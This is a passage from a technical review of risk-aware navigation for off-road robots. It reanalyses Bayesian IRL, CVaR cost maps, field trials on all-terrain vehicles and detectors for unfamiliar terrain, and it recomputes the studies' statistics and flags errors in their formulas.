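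T2 is the only scenario with a steep trade-off. The muddy route was a real shortcut, and the uniform version drove about 3.7 extra units for every unit of mud it avoided. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the mud is, which the study did not measure.

Avoiding mud required a much smaller detour in T1. The Dirichlet version cut the distance in mud by about four fifths with a route 5% longer, or 0.2 extra units of length per unit of mud avoided. It still crossed some mud, as expected when the penalty for mud is finite. The gap between the values for asphalt and mud was larger in the Dirichlet version (2.25, compared with 1.69 in the uniform version), and its route crossed less mud.

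In T3 there was hardly any trade-off between risk and path length. The baseline drove 90% of its route through mud, while the uniform version stayed out of mud and drove slightly less. The baseline probably chose the muddy route because it ranked mud above grass. If so, it had the terrains in the wrong order rather than accepting risk to save distance, and correcting the order adds almost no distance.

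The team tested the difference between the Dirichlet version and the baseline in each scenario:

| Scenario | p-value for risk | p-value for length |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.00000003 | 0.25 |
| T2 | 0.00045 | 0.000013 |
| T3 | 0.0000001 | 0.23 |

The differences in risk are far too large to come from mapping noise. The tests found no significant difference in length in T1 and T3, but with five runs per model they could easily miss a difference of 5%. More importantly, each set of five runs repeats one journey with the same learned weights. The p-values show that the results are repeatable on these three journeys, but they are weak evidence about other villages or other demonstrations, because all three journeys were in one village and the models learned from one set of training drives.

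The lengths also depend on an adjustment to the costs that the paper does not report. A planner that minimises cost needs positive costs, because with negative ones it could lower its total by driving in circles. Asphalt's reward of 1 corresponds to a cost of −1, so someone must have added a constant or rescaled the map. With a constant of 2, the uniform version's costs would be 1 for asphalt and 2.69 for mud, and the robot would accept up to 1.7 extra metres of asphalt to avoid a metre of mud. With a constant of 1.1, the costs would be 0.1 and 1.79, and the robot would accept almost 17 extra metres. The same learned weights could therefore have produced a much shorter or much longer detour in T2.

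### The rule for uncertain terrain never fired

At ε = 0.01, a terrain needs an entropy of at least 0.99 to get the lowest weight, −2. Mud's entropy was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior, so it fell short in both versions. Its weights confirm this, since neither is exactly −2. Both versions therefore used the posterior average for mud, as they did for every other terrain.

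Ellis and colleagues attribute the low ranking of mud to its high uncertainty, but a posterior average of the reward does not penalise uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that planning with this average minimises only the expected loss. The method was therefore risk-neutral in this experiment, although it is called risk-averse.

The mud weight of −0.687 came from the list of allowed values and the prior's ban on ties. The training maps had no mud, so the data cannot favour any mud weight over another. With the uniform prior, −2, −1 and 0 therefore remain equally probable. The value 1 becomes less probable, because asphalt is almost certainly 1 and the prior rules out the candidate in which all three terrains are 1. The driving affected the mud weight only indirectly, by changing how probable a tie was. An average of −0.687 requires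 a probability of about 28% for each of the three lower values and 16% for the value 1. That distribution has an entropy of 0.981, which matches the published figure.

The ban on ties also kept the rule from firing. If the prior had included all 64 candidates, each value of the mud weight would have had a probability of 25%. The weight's entropy would then have been exactly 1, and the rule would have set the weight to −2.

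With the Dirichlet prior, mud's lower weight and lower entropy must also reflect the engineers' stated preferences. This version drove through the least mud in T1, and it's a reasonable way to use what people already know. But it tests whether a robot follows advice about mud, not whether the robot can work out that its training didn't cover mud.

### Why mud ranked below grass

RABRL ranked mud last partly because it gave grass a fairly high weight. With asphalt fixed at 1, the uniform prior gives grass and mud the same average weight, −0.6. After training, the weight for mud was slightly lower, at −0.687, while the weight for grass had risen to −0.258. The weight for grass should have fallen, because the driver avoided grass in the demonstration.

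The formula for the likelihood suggests a reason. Suppose a map has a 10-metre asphalt route and a 13-metre grass route, and asphalt has a weight of 1. If grass has a weight of −2, −1 or 0, the robot almost always takes the asphalt, and its expected reward is about 10. If grass also has a weight of 1, the longer grass route has the higher total, and the expected reward rises to 12.9. At β = 0.3, a grass weight of 1 is therefore exp(0.3 × 2.86), or about 2.4, times as probable as each of the other weights, regardless of which route the human chose.

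Ordinary maximum entropy IRL would reach the opposite conclusion. If grass had a weight of 1, this method would give the asphalt route a probability of only 5%, so a driver taking the asphalt would be strong evidence against that weight. The results differ because maximum entropy IRL includes a normalising constant, Z, which the likelihood in the RABRL paper lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that Z stops the inference from preferring rewards that merely raise the total for every route.

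The team's code may have differed from the paper's formula, but the two-route example reproduces the published weights of grass and mud to within 0.002. Other maps could do the same. A missing constant would also explain the near-certainty about asphalt. If a robot's predicted routes cross 100 asphalt cells, raising asphalt from 0 to 1 multiplies the likelihood by exp(30), or about 10 trillion.

This matters for the main result because averaging puts an unknown terrain near the middle of the allowed range. Suppose better data had shown more clearly that the driver disliked grass, giving it a value of −1. Mud, with all four values equally probable, would average −0.5, so a robot that used averages would have driven into the mud to avoid the grass.

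In that case, though, the threshold rule would have worked as intended. Mud would have had an entropy of 1 and grass an entropy near 0, so only mud would have received −2. The rule can separate unknown terrain from known terrain, but in the experiment the posterior was almost as uncertain about grass (0.974) as about mud (0.981).

### How other settings would change the result

The published entropies determine which weights the rule would produce at any ε:

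| ε | Uniform prior: grass, mud | Dirichlet prior: grass, mud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (used in the tests) | −0.258, −0.687 | −0.687, −1.253 |
| 0.02 | −0.258, −2 | −0.687, −1.253 |
| 0.05 | −2, −2 | −0.687, −1.253 |
| 0.22 | −2, −2 | −0.687, −2 |
| 0.25 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the uniform prior, the rule singles out mud only when ε is between about 0.019 and 0.026. Below that range it has no effect, and above it grass and mud have the same weight. A robot that has to leave the road would then treat grass and mud alike, so a more cautious setting could make it drive through more mud. Ellis and colleagues report the result for ε = 0.05 and take it as an argument for an informed prior. They drove the robot only with ε = 0.01.

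The paper's entropy formula, as printed, does not give the published entropies. It divides by log₂ 64 = 6, for the 64 candidate rewards, but a weight with four possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The result could never exceed 0.33, and the rule could not fire at any ε below 0.67. The published entropies are consistent only with division by 2, so the 6 is probably a slip in the formula, and the experiment was unaffected.

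The range of allowed weights largely sets the penalty for terrain missing from the data, as the prior does in inverse reward design. If the lowest weight had been −20 instead of −2, with the same probabilities, the average weight for mud would have been about −5.8 instead of −0.69. The paper recommends a wider or unevenly spaced set of weights when one terrain may be many times worse than another.

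Entropy is an awkward measure of danger because it ignores the size of the weights, so changing −2 to −20 leaves it the same. It can even rank two terrains the wrong way round. Suppose the first terrain is equally likely to be −2 or 1, and the second is equally likely to have any of the four values. The first is twice as likely to have the worst value, but its entropy is only 0.5, so at most settings the rule would give it the average, −0.5. The second has an entropy of 1 and gets −2. CVaR, which averages the worst part of the distribution, would avoid this problem. For mud under the uniform prior, the average of the worst 40% is −1.7.

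A simpler rule might have done as well as either. A program could count the cells of each terrain in the training maps and give the lowest weight to any terrain with a count of zero. The maps contained no mud cells, so this rule would have set mud to −2 and left grass unchanged, without computing a posterior. The study did not include this comparison, so it's unclear how much the Bayesian calculation adds. It should add most for terrain that appears in the data a few times, or that appears often but never where the driver had a choice.

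### What the simulation made easy

The simulator correctly labeled the terrain in every pixel, so the robot never mistook mud for dirt or wet asphalt. Mud had its own label even though it was missing from training. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that RABRL needs a separate label for any terrain whose weight is uncertain. Without one, RABRL would have the same problem that inverse reward design had when the classifier had no class for lava.

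The robot also mapped the area before each test, so that perception and mapping errors would not obscure the effect of the reward. The planner therefore had the mud's location from the start. A robot that detects mud only once it is within sensor range may already have driven partway down the short route, and turning back would add to the detour. The 63% in T2 could be an underestimate for such a robot.

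The study assumes that mud is dangerous, but it reports no runs in which the vehicle got stuck. Clearpath Robotics advertises the vehicle's "effortless mobility through soft soils, vegetation, thick muds" on its product page, *Warthog*. If the manufacturer's claim holds for this mud, the detour in T2 wasted time and energy. RABRL would have taken the detour anyway, because its training could not show what the vehicle can handle.

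The risk score is a share of the route, so it also falls when the route gets longer. This hardly matters here, because ranking the models by approximate distance in mud gives the same order as ranking them by published score.

### Later work on the terrain labels

Four of the five researchers have since worked on removing the need for ready-made labels. *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-Seg, a program that groups similar-looking ground in a robot's video without human labels or a fixed list of classes. It divides each frame into about 200 patches and describes each patch with features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. It then clusters the patches within stretches of 100 frames, merges those that match into regions, and clusters the regions across the whole video so that the same ground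 keeps the same label throughout.

The team tested Frontier-Seg on two collections of off-road video, RUGD and RELLIS-3D. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the terrain classes, where 100% is a perfect match. Frontier-Seg scored 34% on RUGD and 31% on RELLIS-3D, compared with 14% on both for DiffCut, an earlier method that they adapted to video. Frontier-Seg also labelled over 80% of pixels correctly. A method that scores much higher on pixels than on classes usually handles large, common areas well and small or rare ones badly, which would be a problem if mud is one of the rare classes. The team also used human labels to match each cluster to a terrain for scoring, and a robot in a new place would not have those labels.

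Frontier-Seg must process a complete video before assigning final labels, so it cannot yet guide a robot in real time, and the researchers leave its use for navigation to future work. Combining it with RABRL would also be difficult. Frontier-Seg sorted the ground into 50 clusters in these tests, and four possible weights for each would give 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidate rewards, far too many to evaluate one by one as RABRL does. The 2021 paper suggests handling larger sets of rewards by sampling randomly from the posterior.

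## What does caution gain on real vehicles, and what does it cost in distance and time?

Unlike the simulated robot in the muddy village, outdoor vehicles don't know the terrain class of every pixel and haven't mapped the area in advance. Two trials on a full-size all-terrain vehicle compared a cautious planner with a risk-neutral one on the same course. In the 2023 trial, caution added 6% to the distance and 11% to the driving time without reducing interventions. In the 2026 trial, caution lowered the average speed by 6%, and the cautious version was the only one of four to avoid every man-made obstacle. In both trials, a better cost map reduced interventions more than caution did.

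### Sixteen cost models on a 1.6-kilometre course

For the 2023 trial, Triest and colleagues trained 16 small lidar-only networks by IRL on about an hour of human driving. Each training step updated one network, picked at random. On the vehicle, each network produced a cost map, and the program used CVaR to combine the 16 costs in each cell. The team drove with three settings, which averaged the highest 10% of the costs, all of them, or the lowest 10%. Since 10% of 16 is 1.6, the cautious setting used only the one or two highest costs in each cell.

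The course, near Pittsburgh, included slopes and tall grass, with waypoints 50 metres apart. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or had passed a waypoint without coming within 4 metres of it. For comparison, the team also drove with a hand-built map that marked tall objects as obstacles, keeping the rest of the software the same.

| Cost map | Distance | Average speed | Driving time | Interventions |
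|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built obstacle map | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s | 456 s | 7 |
| Learned, best 10% of costs | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s | 456 s | 4 |
| Learned, mean cost | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s | 455 s | 3 |
| Learned, worst 10% of costs | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s | 507 s | 4 |

With the cautious setting, the vehicle drove 94 metres farther, took 52 seconds longer and needed one more intervention than with the mean-cost setting. Driving times are distance divided by speed, and all the figures exclude the stretches that the safety driver drove. The 57% reduction in interventions reported in the paper's abstract is the drop from seven to three. That reduction came from learning the costs rather than from caution, since the setting with three interventions was risk-neutral.

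The cautious setting mostly changed how the vehicle treated grass. At one corner, the learned maps let it cut across grass about 15 centimetres high, which the hand-built map marked as an obstacle. At a patch about 25 centimetres high, the cautious vehicle took a longer way round. Runs using the hand-built map and some of the learned maps went straight across, so the detour probably added little safety.

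The training drives had gone through tall grass and bushes and down steep gravel slopes. The trial therefore tested caution on ground that the networks had seen but scored differently, and it had nothing like the mud in the village. Caution can only help where the risk-neutral map underestimates a hazard, and this course may have had few such places.

The intervention count could also hide a benefit of caution, because it combines imminent crashes with missed waypoints. A vehicle that steers around a waypoint in tall grass is counted the same as one about to hit a tree. A cautious planner could plausibly have fewer near-crashes, more missed waypoints, and the same total.

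The set-up also limited how much distance and time caution could add. The planner looked 9 seconds ahead, or about 32 metres at the top speed of 3.5 metres per second, and had to return to a waypoint every 50 metres, so it could never have chosen a detour like the one in the village that made the route 63% longer. All four average speeds were close to the speed limit, which left little room for them to differ.

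The team also found that greater caution raised the cost of tall grass and slopes relative to other ground in the neural networks' cost maps, while trails and solid obstacles kept their relative costs. With 16 linear models, the maps hardly changed. This is probably because the training objective for a linear reward has a single peak, so all 16 models reach nearly the same weights wherever the data determine them. CVaR then equals the mean, and the risk setting has no effect. But models that agree can still share an error, for example if the true cost depends on a combination of features that no linear formula can express.

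### Traffic cones on a snowy trail

In *TravSUITE*, a single network replaces the ensemble. For each map cell, it outputs a probability for each of several cost levels, and the program takes the CVaR of that distribution as the cell's cost. More cautious settings raise this cost when the probability is spread across levels, but barely change it when nearly all the probability is on one level. The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet seen (inpainting), using later views from the same drive as training targets.

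Triest and colleagues tested four systems on a 1.4-kilometre course in winter, with snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles:

- **Full network, risk-neutral.** It uses the mean of each cell's cost distribution.
- **Full network, cautious.** It uses CVaR, with a risk setting that changes during the drive.
- **Cost formula.** It applies a hand-designed formula to the inpainted map, with coefficients tuned by IRL.
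- **Small network.** It learns costs by IRL without inpainting.

The safety driver intervened only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The collision count is the number of interventions due to obstacles, so it can include cases where the vehicle touched nothing.

| System | Path-matching score, site 1 / site 2 | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed | Top speed |
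|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, risk-neutral | 1.39 / 1.40 | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| Full network, cautious | same network | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |
| Cost formula | 1.46 / 1.40 | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Small network | 1.52 / 1.50 | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |

The path-matching scores, where lower is better, come from recorded human drives. The full network scored nearly the same at the two sites, but these scores did not predict that its risk-neutral version would plan a path through the traffic cones, which were absent from its training data. The cost formula did not distinguish the cones from the tall vegetation beside the trail. With CVaR, the cones' cost was high enough that the vehicle drove around them through the grass.

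This is the clearest field example of caution helping with something missing from the training data. Caution helped because the network spread its probability over several cost levels at the cones. Training doesn't guarantee that spread. If a network puts nearly all its probability on a wrong cost, CVaR changes little. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and expect a more principled method to do better on unfamiliar terrain.

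The abstract reports 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. Both figures appear to compare the cautious full network with the small network, which differ in size and inpainting as well as caution. The 80% figure comes from adding collisions to interventions, which gives five errors for the small network and one for the cautious network. But the paper defines interventions to include collisions, so this sum counts one event twice. Interventions alone fell from four to one, or 75%. The 5% figure matches the increase in top speed, while average speed rose by 3.7%.

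Comparing the two versions of the full network isolates the effect of caution. With caution, collisions fell from two to none, interventions fell from two to one, and average speed dropped by 6%, which adds about 20 seconds over 1.4 kilometres. (The results table lists two collisions for the risk-neutral version, but the text mentions only one.) The paper gives no route lengths, so caution's effect on distance is unknown.

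Caution made the vehicle safer but slower, whereas the better map made it both safer and faster. With the risk-neutral full network, the vehicle needed half as many interventions as with the small one and drove 11% faster. At one point, the small network assigned a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view. The next waypoint was directly behind the vegetation, so the vehicle drove into a dead end and got stuck. The three systems with inpainting inferred from the surroundings that the hidden ground probably had a high cost, and they took a longer path along the trail. Their speed limits also changed less from moment to moment, so the vehicle braked less often.

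### Why mild caution was fastest for smaller robots

*EVORA* makes its planner cautious about traction by simulating the robot's motion with the average of the worst fraction α of predicted traction values. A separate detector handles terrain missing from the training data, so α accounts only for variation in traction on familiar terrain.

Cai and colleagues simulated a robot crossing 40 random maps, with five draws of traction on each. A run failed if the robot reached a patch with no traction, hit an obstacle or got stuck. On the hardest maps, where vegetation covered 70% of the central zone, the success rate rose as α decreased from 1, then levelled off and finally fell. A hand-set penalty on vegetation reached the highest success rate, as in the team's 2022 simulations. CVaR gave the better trade-off only at success rates below 90%.

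Extreme caution failed because the simulated paths became too short. The planner looks 10 seconds ahead at up to 3 metres per second, so with full traction it can examine a path of 30 metres. In an invented example, a patch of vegetation has an 80% chance of full traction and a 20% chance of none:

| α | Traction assumed by the planner | Longest path it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 24 m |
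| 0.8 | 0.75 | 22.5 m |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 15 m |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 m |

At α = 0.2, the simulated robot never moves, however it steers, so the planner has no basis for choosing a direction. At slightly higher values, the planner may detect an obstacle but not the way around it, and the real robot then stops or circles in front of the obstacle. The whole-route planner, which takes the CVaR of the total cost, also performed worse at low α.

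Cai and colleagues then raced a 33-centimetre car around an indoor track with turf and artificial trees. The car had learned traction from 10 minutes of driving. On each lap it could take a short cut through vegetation or a clear detour. They ran five two-lap races at each setting. α = 0.8 gave the best times, and the car finished every race. At α = 1 the plan was based on average grip, and the car kept turning too late for the short cut. At lower, more cautious settings, the plan allowed for poor grip, and the car swung wide to enter the short cut cleanly, but it was slower at α = 0.6 than at 0.8.

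Mild caution therefore helped the car use the shorter route. In a cost map, caution increases the penalty on doubtful ground, which pushes the robot away from it. In this planner, caution changes the predicted motion, so the robot can still cross doubtful ground but leaves more room for error. The whole-route planner consistently took the detour, and with α below 1 the car often stopped near obstacles.

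The team repeated the comparison outdoors with Spot, a four-legged robot, using five minutes of training data. Over six trials per planner, α = 0.9 gave the best times and success rate. A planner that heavily penalized grass and bushes did badly because they covered most of the test area. It struggled to find an acceptable path, and people had to intervene. Mild caution worked best on both robots, but the car was tested at only three values of α.

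### Mixing the average with the worst case

Another way to soften caution is to combine CVaR with the mean. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, trained a network to predict the distribution of speeds a vehicle would achieve, given the terrain class and the commanded speed. The planner used a risk-adjusted speed:

speed = β × CVaR + (1 − β) × mean

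Here CVaR is the average of the slowest 10% of outcomes. At β = 0 the planner ignores risk, and at β = 1 it uses only the slowest outcomes.

The team tested this in a detailed simulation of a Clearpath Warthog, the vehicle from the village study. About a quarter of the bushes would stop the vehicle, but the terrain labels did not distinguish them from harmless grass. After three minutes of training data, the vehicle had to reach goals up to about 35 metres away within 40 seconds. As β rose from 0 to 0.6, the success rate rose from 42% to 72%, while average speed fell moderately. Above about 0.8, the vehicle became too cautious. The average speeds include only successful trials, so they leave out the time lost in the bushes during failed trials at lower values of β.

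In a simpler grid test with 1,000 trials per setting, Cai and colleagues compared β values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The even mixture (β = 0.5) had the shortest average travel time. The risk-neutral planner had the longest, which is odd because a planner that minimises expected time should have the shortest.

The explanation is probably that this planner averaged speeds instead of times. If a robot can cross a one-metre cell at 1 metre per second half the time and 0.1 the other half, its average speed is 0.55 metres per second, which implies a crossing time of 1.8 seconds. But the crossing takes either 1 second or 10 seconds, so the true average is 5.5 seconds. Risk-neutral planning by speed underestimates the time by a factor of three in this example. With β = 0.5, the risk-adjusted speed is 0.325 metres per second and the estimate rises to 3.1 seconds, which is closer to the true average. At β =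 1, the estimate is 10 seconds, which is too high. Part of the apparent benefit of caution therefore comes from correcting an error that a planner averaging times would not make.

### Settings that change during the drive

*STEP*, the CVaR planner with hand-designed hazards, ran on wheeled and legged robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition run by a US defence research agency. The final was held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Fan and colleagues report that the planner found safe paths through all six of the difficult sections they describe, including office corridors about 1.5 metres wide, a messy warehouse, a drop down a flight of stairs, and a cave opening where the floor rose as the ceiling came down.

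These results show that a robot can plan with CVaR in real time on difficult ground, but the team did not compare risk settings in the competition, so what caution gained there is unknown. The team compared them in the 50 simulated runs, where the goals were only 8 metres away and the robot had perfect positioning and steering.

In field tests in an abandoned subway in Los Angeles, the estimated risk was high wherever the sensors had poor coverage and fell once the robot came closer and saw the ground properly. Caution caused by uncertainty about the ground's shape can therefore fade as the robot gathers data, allowing it to end a detour early. A closer look doesn't resolve uncertainty about a missing reward, because the robot can see mud clearly and still not know how undesirable it is.

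When a trapped robot running *STEP* relaxes its risk limit to escape, it heads for a nearby safe spot, crossing as little dangerous ground as possible. Other recovery routines back the robot out of a steep tilt or wiggle it free.

At each update, *TravSUITE* makes the planner slightly more cautious if the vehicle is moving faster than an upper threshold and slightly less cautious if it is moving slower than a lower one. On most of the snow course, the setting stayed at its most cautious value, α = 0.2 in the convention used here. It rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 in a few areas with denser vegetation, where the team says the vehicle needed the higher values.

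This rule may have a flaw on soft ground. A vehicle that slows down because its wheels are sinking would accept more risk just when it should turn back. As future work, Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting β according to the difference between the commanded and achieved speeds. This could avoid the problem because a bogged-down vehicle falls short of its commanded speed, whereas one commanded to go slowly reaches it.

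### How much longer than a human driver's route?

Viswanath and colleagues compare the long-range planner that uses their map of passable ground with a human driver. This helps show whether the planner takes a sensible route, which comparing a cautious planner with a neutral one can't do. The planner has no risk setting, but the comparison shows how much distance autonomous driving adds in total, whatever the cause. An operator first drove a Warthog by remote control along seven routes. The vehicle then drove them autonomously, with the long-range planner choosing waypoints and a short-range planner steering between them. On four routes, it also drove with the short-range planner alone.

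| Route | Human | With long-range planner | Short-range planner alone | Interventions, with / alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 m | 335 m (+5%) | 360 m (+13%) | 0 / 3 |
| 2 | 379 m | 386 m (+2%) | 392 m (+3%) | 1 / 2 |
| 3 | 765 m | 810 m (+6%) | 901 m (+18%) | 1 / 8 |
| 4 | 195 m | 220 m (+13%) | 236 m (+21%) | 0 / 1 |
| 5 | 393 m | 425 m (+8%) | – | 2 / – |
| 6 | 1,680 m | 1,714 m (+2%) | – | 3 / – |
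| 7 | 1,680 m | 1,956 m (+16%) | – | 1 / – |

On the four routes driven with both systems, the vehicle travelled 5.5% farther than the human with the long-range planner and 13.9% farther with the short-range planner alone. Both figures compare total distances. The paper's 7.4% figure for all seven routes is the average of the seven percentages, and comparing total distances gives 8.0%. Interventions on the four routes fell from 14 with the short-range planner alone to 2 with the long-range planner, although eight of the 14 occurred on Route 3.

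As with inpainting, better information made the drive shorter and safer. On Route 1, an embankment hid the flat ground behind it from the onboard sensors. With the short-range planner, the vehicle climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to a lake. With the long-range planner, which had aerial data on the terrain, it went around. The team did not test the short-range planner alone on Routes 5 to 7 because they considered it unsafe there, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of the long-range map.

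Some of the remaining extra distance came from excess caution. The map's penalties for boundaries between grass and brush were too high, and on Route 4 the vehicle went around lightly wooded ground that a person would have driven through. Viswanath and colleagues attribute this to training data that rarely marks unusual ground as passable. They attribute most of the extra distance to small steering deviations and local detours around obstacles.

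Routes 6 and 7 led to the same goal. Route 7 was 14% longer, and the planner rated it slightly worse per metre, but it needed one intervention, compared with three on Route 6. Each route was driven only once, so this difference may be due to chance.

Human drivers also don't necessarily take the shortest reasonable route. On 356 recorded drives from other sites, the best-matching paths on the learned map were about 11% shorter than the driven ones. Drivers often choose a familiar or comfortable route. A 5.5% overhead relative to a human route therefore doesn't measure the extra distance required for safety.

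### Choosing the risk setting

Triest and colleagues concluded in 2023 that choosing the right CVaR value was an open problem, and that the choice depends on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences. Results from one system offer little guidance for another. The cautious setting was α = 0.1 for the 16 networks, and *TravSUITE* mostly ran at 0.2, with α applied to learned costs in both cases. *EVORA* applies α to traction instead, and did best at 0.8 or 0.9. The same α also has almost no effect on a narrow distribution and a large effect on a wide one, so a team has to retune it whenever it changes the model.

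One way to compare settings is to give each intervention a price in seconds, k, and add it to the driving time. In the 2023 trial, the mean-cost setting had the shortest driving time and the fewest interventions, so it wins at any k. For the snow course, if each system drove the full 1.4 kilometres, the totals are:

| System | Driving time plus interventions |
|---|---|
| Full network, risk-neutral | 292 s + 2k |
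| Full network, cautious | 312 s + k |
| Cost formula | 268 s + k |
| Small network | 323 s + 4k |

The cautious version beats the risk-neutral one if the penalty k for an intervention is more than about 20 seconds, which it almost certainly should be. But the cost formula beats the cautious version by 44 seconds at any k. The formula's one intervention was a collision, so the ranking changes only if a collision is penalized at least 44 seconds more than another kind of intervention. A large vehicle hitting a tree or a person would easily justify that extra penalty, but one hitting a plastic cone might not.

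Recorded human drives could also help a team choose the risk setting. In 2023, Triest and colleagues used the mean of the 16 networks for all their path-matching scores, but a team could compute the score at every risk setting and keep the setting that best matches the drivers. This would show how cautious people are on ground they know, but it could not set the right level of caution for mud if nobody in the recordings had the choice of driving through it.

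### What a single run can show

The 2023 trial and the snow trial each list one result per setting, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If two systems were equally prone to interventions and had ten between them, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about one time in three. On these counts alone, even the learned maps' advantage over the hand-built map is therefore uncertain, although all three learned settings did better than the hand-built map and the learned maps also scored better on path matching.

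The difference between three and four interventions carries almost no information. If those were the true averages, and interventions occurred independently, a team would need about 55 runs (88 kilometres) at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Five runs at each setting would be enough to detect a true difference between seven and three.

The cautious version had no collisions in the snow, but this is also weak evidence about its collision rate. A system that averaged three collisions per run would still finish a run without one about one time in 20. A car with a 55% chance of completing each race would complete all five about as often, so the five completions at α = 0.8 in the *EVORA* races are consistent with a wide range of completion rates. Successive runs on one course also may not be independent, because wheels flatten grass and pack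 down snow.

Distance is a steadier measure than interventions because every metre of the 2023 course contributed to it. The extra 94 metres are consistent with the detours the team saw around grass. But without repeated runs, we can't tell how much the distance would vary at a fixed setting.

A single run can show how a particular failure happens. At the cones, the cost maps and planned paths show why the risk-neutral vehicle failed and what CVaR changed, which is more convincing than the difference between two collisions and none. A team can also feed the recorded sensor data to the planner at several risk settings, so that one drive provides thousands of comparisons of planned length on identical ground. The recording cannot show whether the vehicle would have got through on the shorter path, so the team still has to drive it.

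## How can a robot detect terrain unlike its training data?

A planner can treat unfamiliar terrain cautiously only if something identifies it as unfamiliar. In the snow trial, the network's uncertainty happened to be high for the traffic cones, but a team can't rely on that. Out-of-distribution detectors identify unfamiliar terrain more directly. They compare each patch of ground with the training data, give it an unfamiliarity score, and flag it if the score passes a threshold.

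Published detectors do better than guessing, but they miss some unfamiliar terrain and flag a lot of harmless ground. At a second site, one detector was barely better than guessing. The tests mostly measure how well detectors find vehicles, buildings, vegetation or unusual slopes, so they provide little evidence about mud.

### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What it computes | Cost to run | How it fails |
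|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | Spread of several models' predictions | One evaluation per model | All models make the same mistake |
| Reconstruction error | How badly a network trained to copy known ground copies a new patch | One extra network | It copies new ground well, or known ground in shadow badly |
| Gaussian process | A variance that grows with distance from stored examples | Rises steeply with the number of examples | Ground with similar features behaves differently |
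| Feature density | How common the patch's features were in training | One extra evaluation | The features don't distinguish new ground from old |

Triest and colleagues' 16 cost networks belong to the first kind. Their disagreement comes from random differences in training, so it may be small even on unfamiliar terrain. Dropout uses fewer resources because it gets several predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it. Cai and colleagues note that separate networks usually work better, but that memory and computing time are scarce on a robot.

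Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, used reconstruction error on a four-legged robot. A pretrained vision network describes each segment of the camera image with up to 384 numbers. A small network squeezes these through a layer of 32 numbers and tries to recover the originals. It trains only on ground the robot has walked over, so the error L should be low on similar ground and high on trees or sky. If L is above its average μ on walked ground, the confidence is:

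confidence = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2k²σ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error on ground the robot has walked on, and k sets the tolerance. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make confidence rise with the error.) Confidence drops below 0.5 when the error is 2.4 standard deviations above average at k = 2, or 3.5 at k = 3.

In an Oxford park, a robot learned to follow a footpath from less than two minutes of human control, then walked it three times. On two runs, Mattamala and colleagues used k = 2 and let the system accept at most 15% of low-confidence segments as walkable. On the other run, they loosened the tolerance to k = 3 and 30%, and the robot headed for patches of mud that looked like the path, so the operator had to steer it back. They changed both settings at once and made only one such run, so it isn't clear which setting mattered.

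A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from stored examples, giving more weight to those with similar features. With one noise-free example and a starting variance of 1, a common version gives:

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of features, and ℓ is a length scale. The variance is 0.22 when d is ℓ/2, 0.63 when d is ℓ and 0.98 when d is 2ℓ. Far from all examples, the prediction returns to a default value. If that default is zero roughness, the model predicts that unknown ground is perfectly smooth, and only the variance shows that no nearby examples support the prediction.

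*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest et al., 2024) used a Gaussian process to predict roughness on an all-terrain vehicle after less than a minute of driving. Exact Gaussian process calculations take about eight times as long when the number of examples doubles, so a robot can store only a limited number. When its memory is full, *SALON* discards an example of the most common combination of terrain and speed, which preserves examples of rare ground. A separate test treats a cell as impassable if its visual features are far from every cluster in a reference set. On one drive, the system detected a shattered television in the bushes.

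The simplest density detectors need no neural network of their own. *STONE Dataset* (2026) describes each small block of ground by three geometric features and fits one normal distribution to the blocks the robot drove over. It labels other blocks as potentially traversable if their squared distance from the average, scaled by the spread of the driven blocks, is below a cut-off (7.8 for the 95% region). By design, this cut-off rejects 5% of ground that is just like the driven ground. A single normal distribution can also treat unfamiliar ground as familiar. If the robot drove only on flat ground and steep ramps, a medium slope would be close to the average and count as highly familiar.

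A nearest-neighbour test avoids that problem by comparing new data with individual examples. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, summarise each camera image as 384 numbers with the pretrained network DINOv2. An image counts as new if it is unusually far from the nearest image a person has labelled. This score doesn't show where in the image the unfamiliar ground is, and a small patch of mud in a familiar scene may hardly change it. A second score, based on reconstruction error, locates the least familiar pixel.

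### How *EVORA* counts evidence

*EVORA* detects unfamiliar terrain with two networks. The first predicts a probability for each of several traction values from the heights and terrain classes around a map cell. The second, a normalising flow, estimates how common the first network's internal features for that cell were in training.

A normalising flow passes the features through a chain of reversible functions, chosen so that the transformed training data follow a simple distribution, such as a standard normal. The density of a new point is the density of its transformed value under that distribution, multiplied by the factor by which the functions stretch or shrink the space around the point. For example, if the flow halves a single feature, a value of 2 becomes 1. The standard normal density at 1 is 0.24, so the density at the original value is 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12.

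*EVORA* then expresses its belief as a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. It has one number per outcome, which works like a count of past observations:

counts = prior counts + evidence × predicted probabilities

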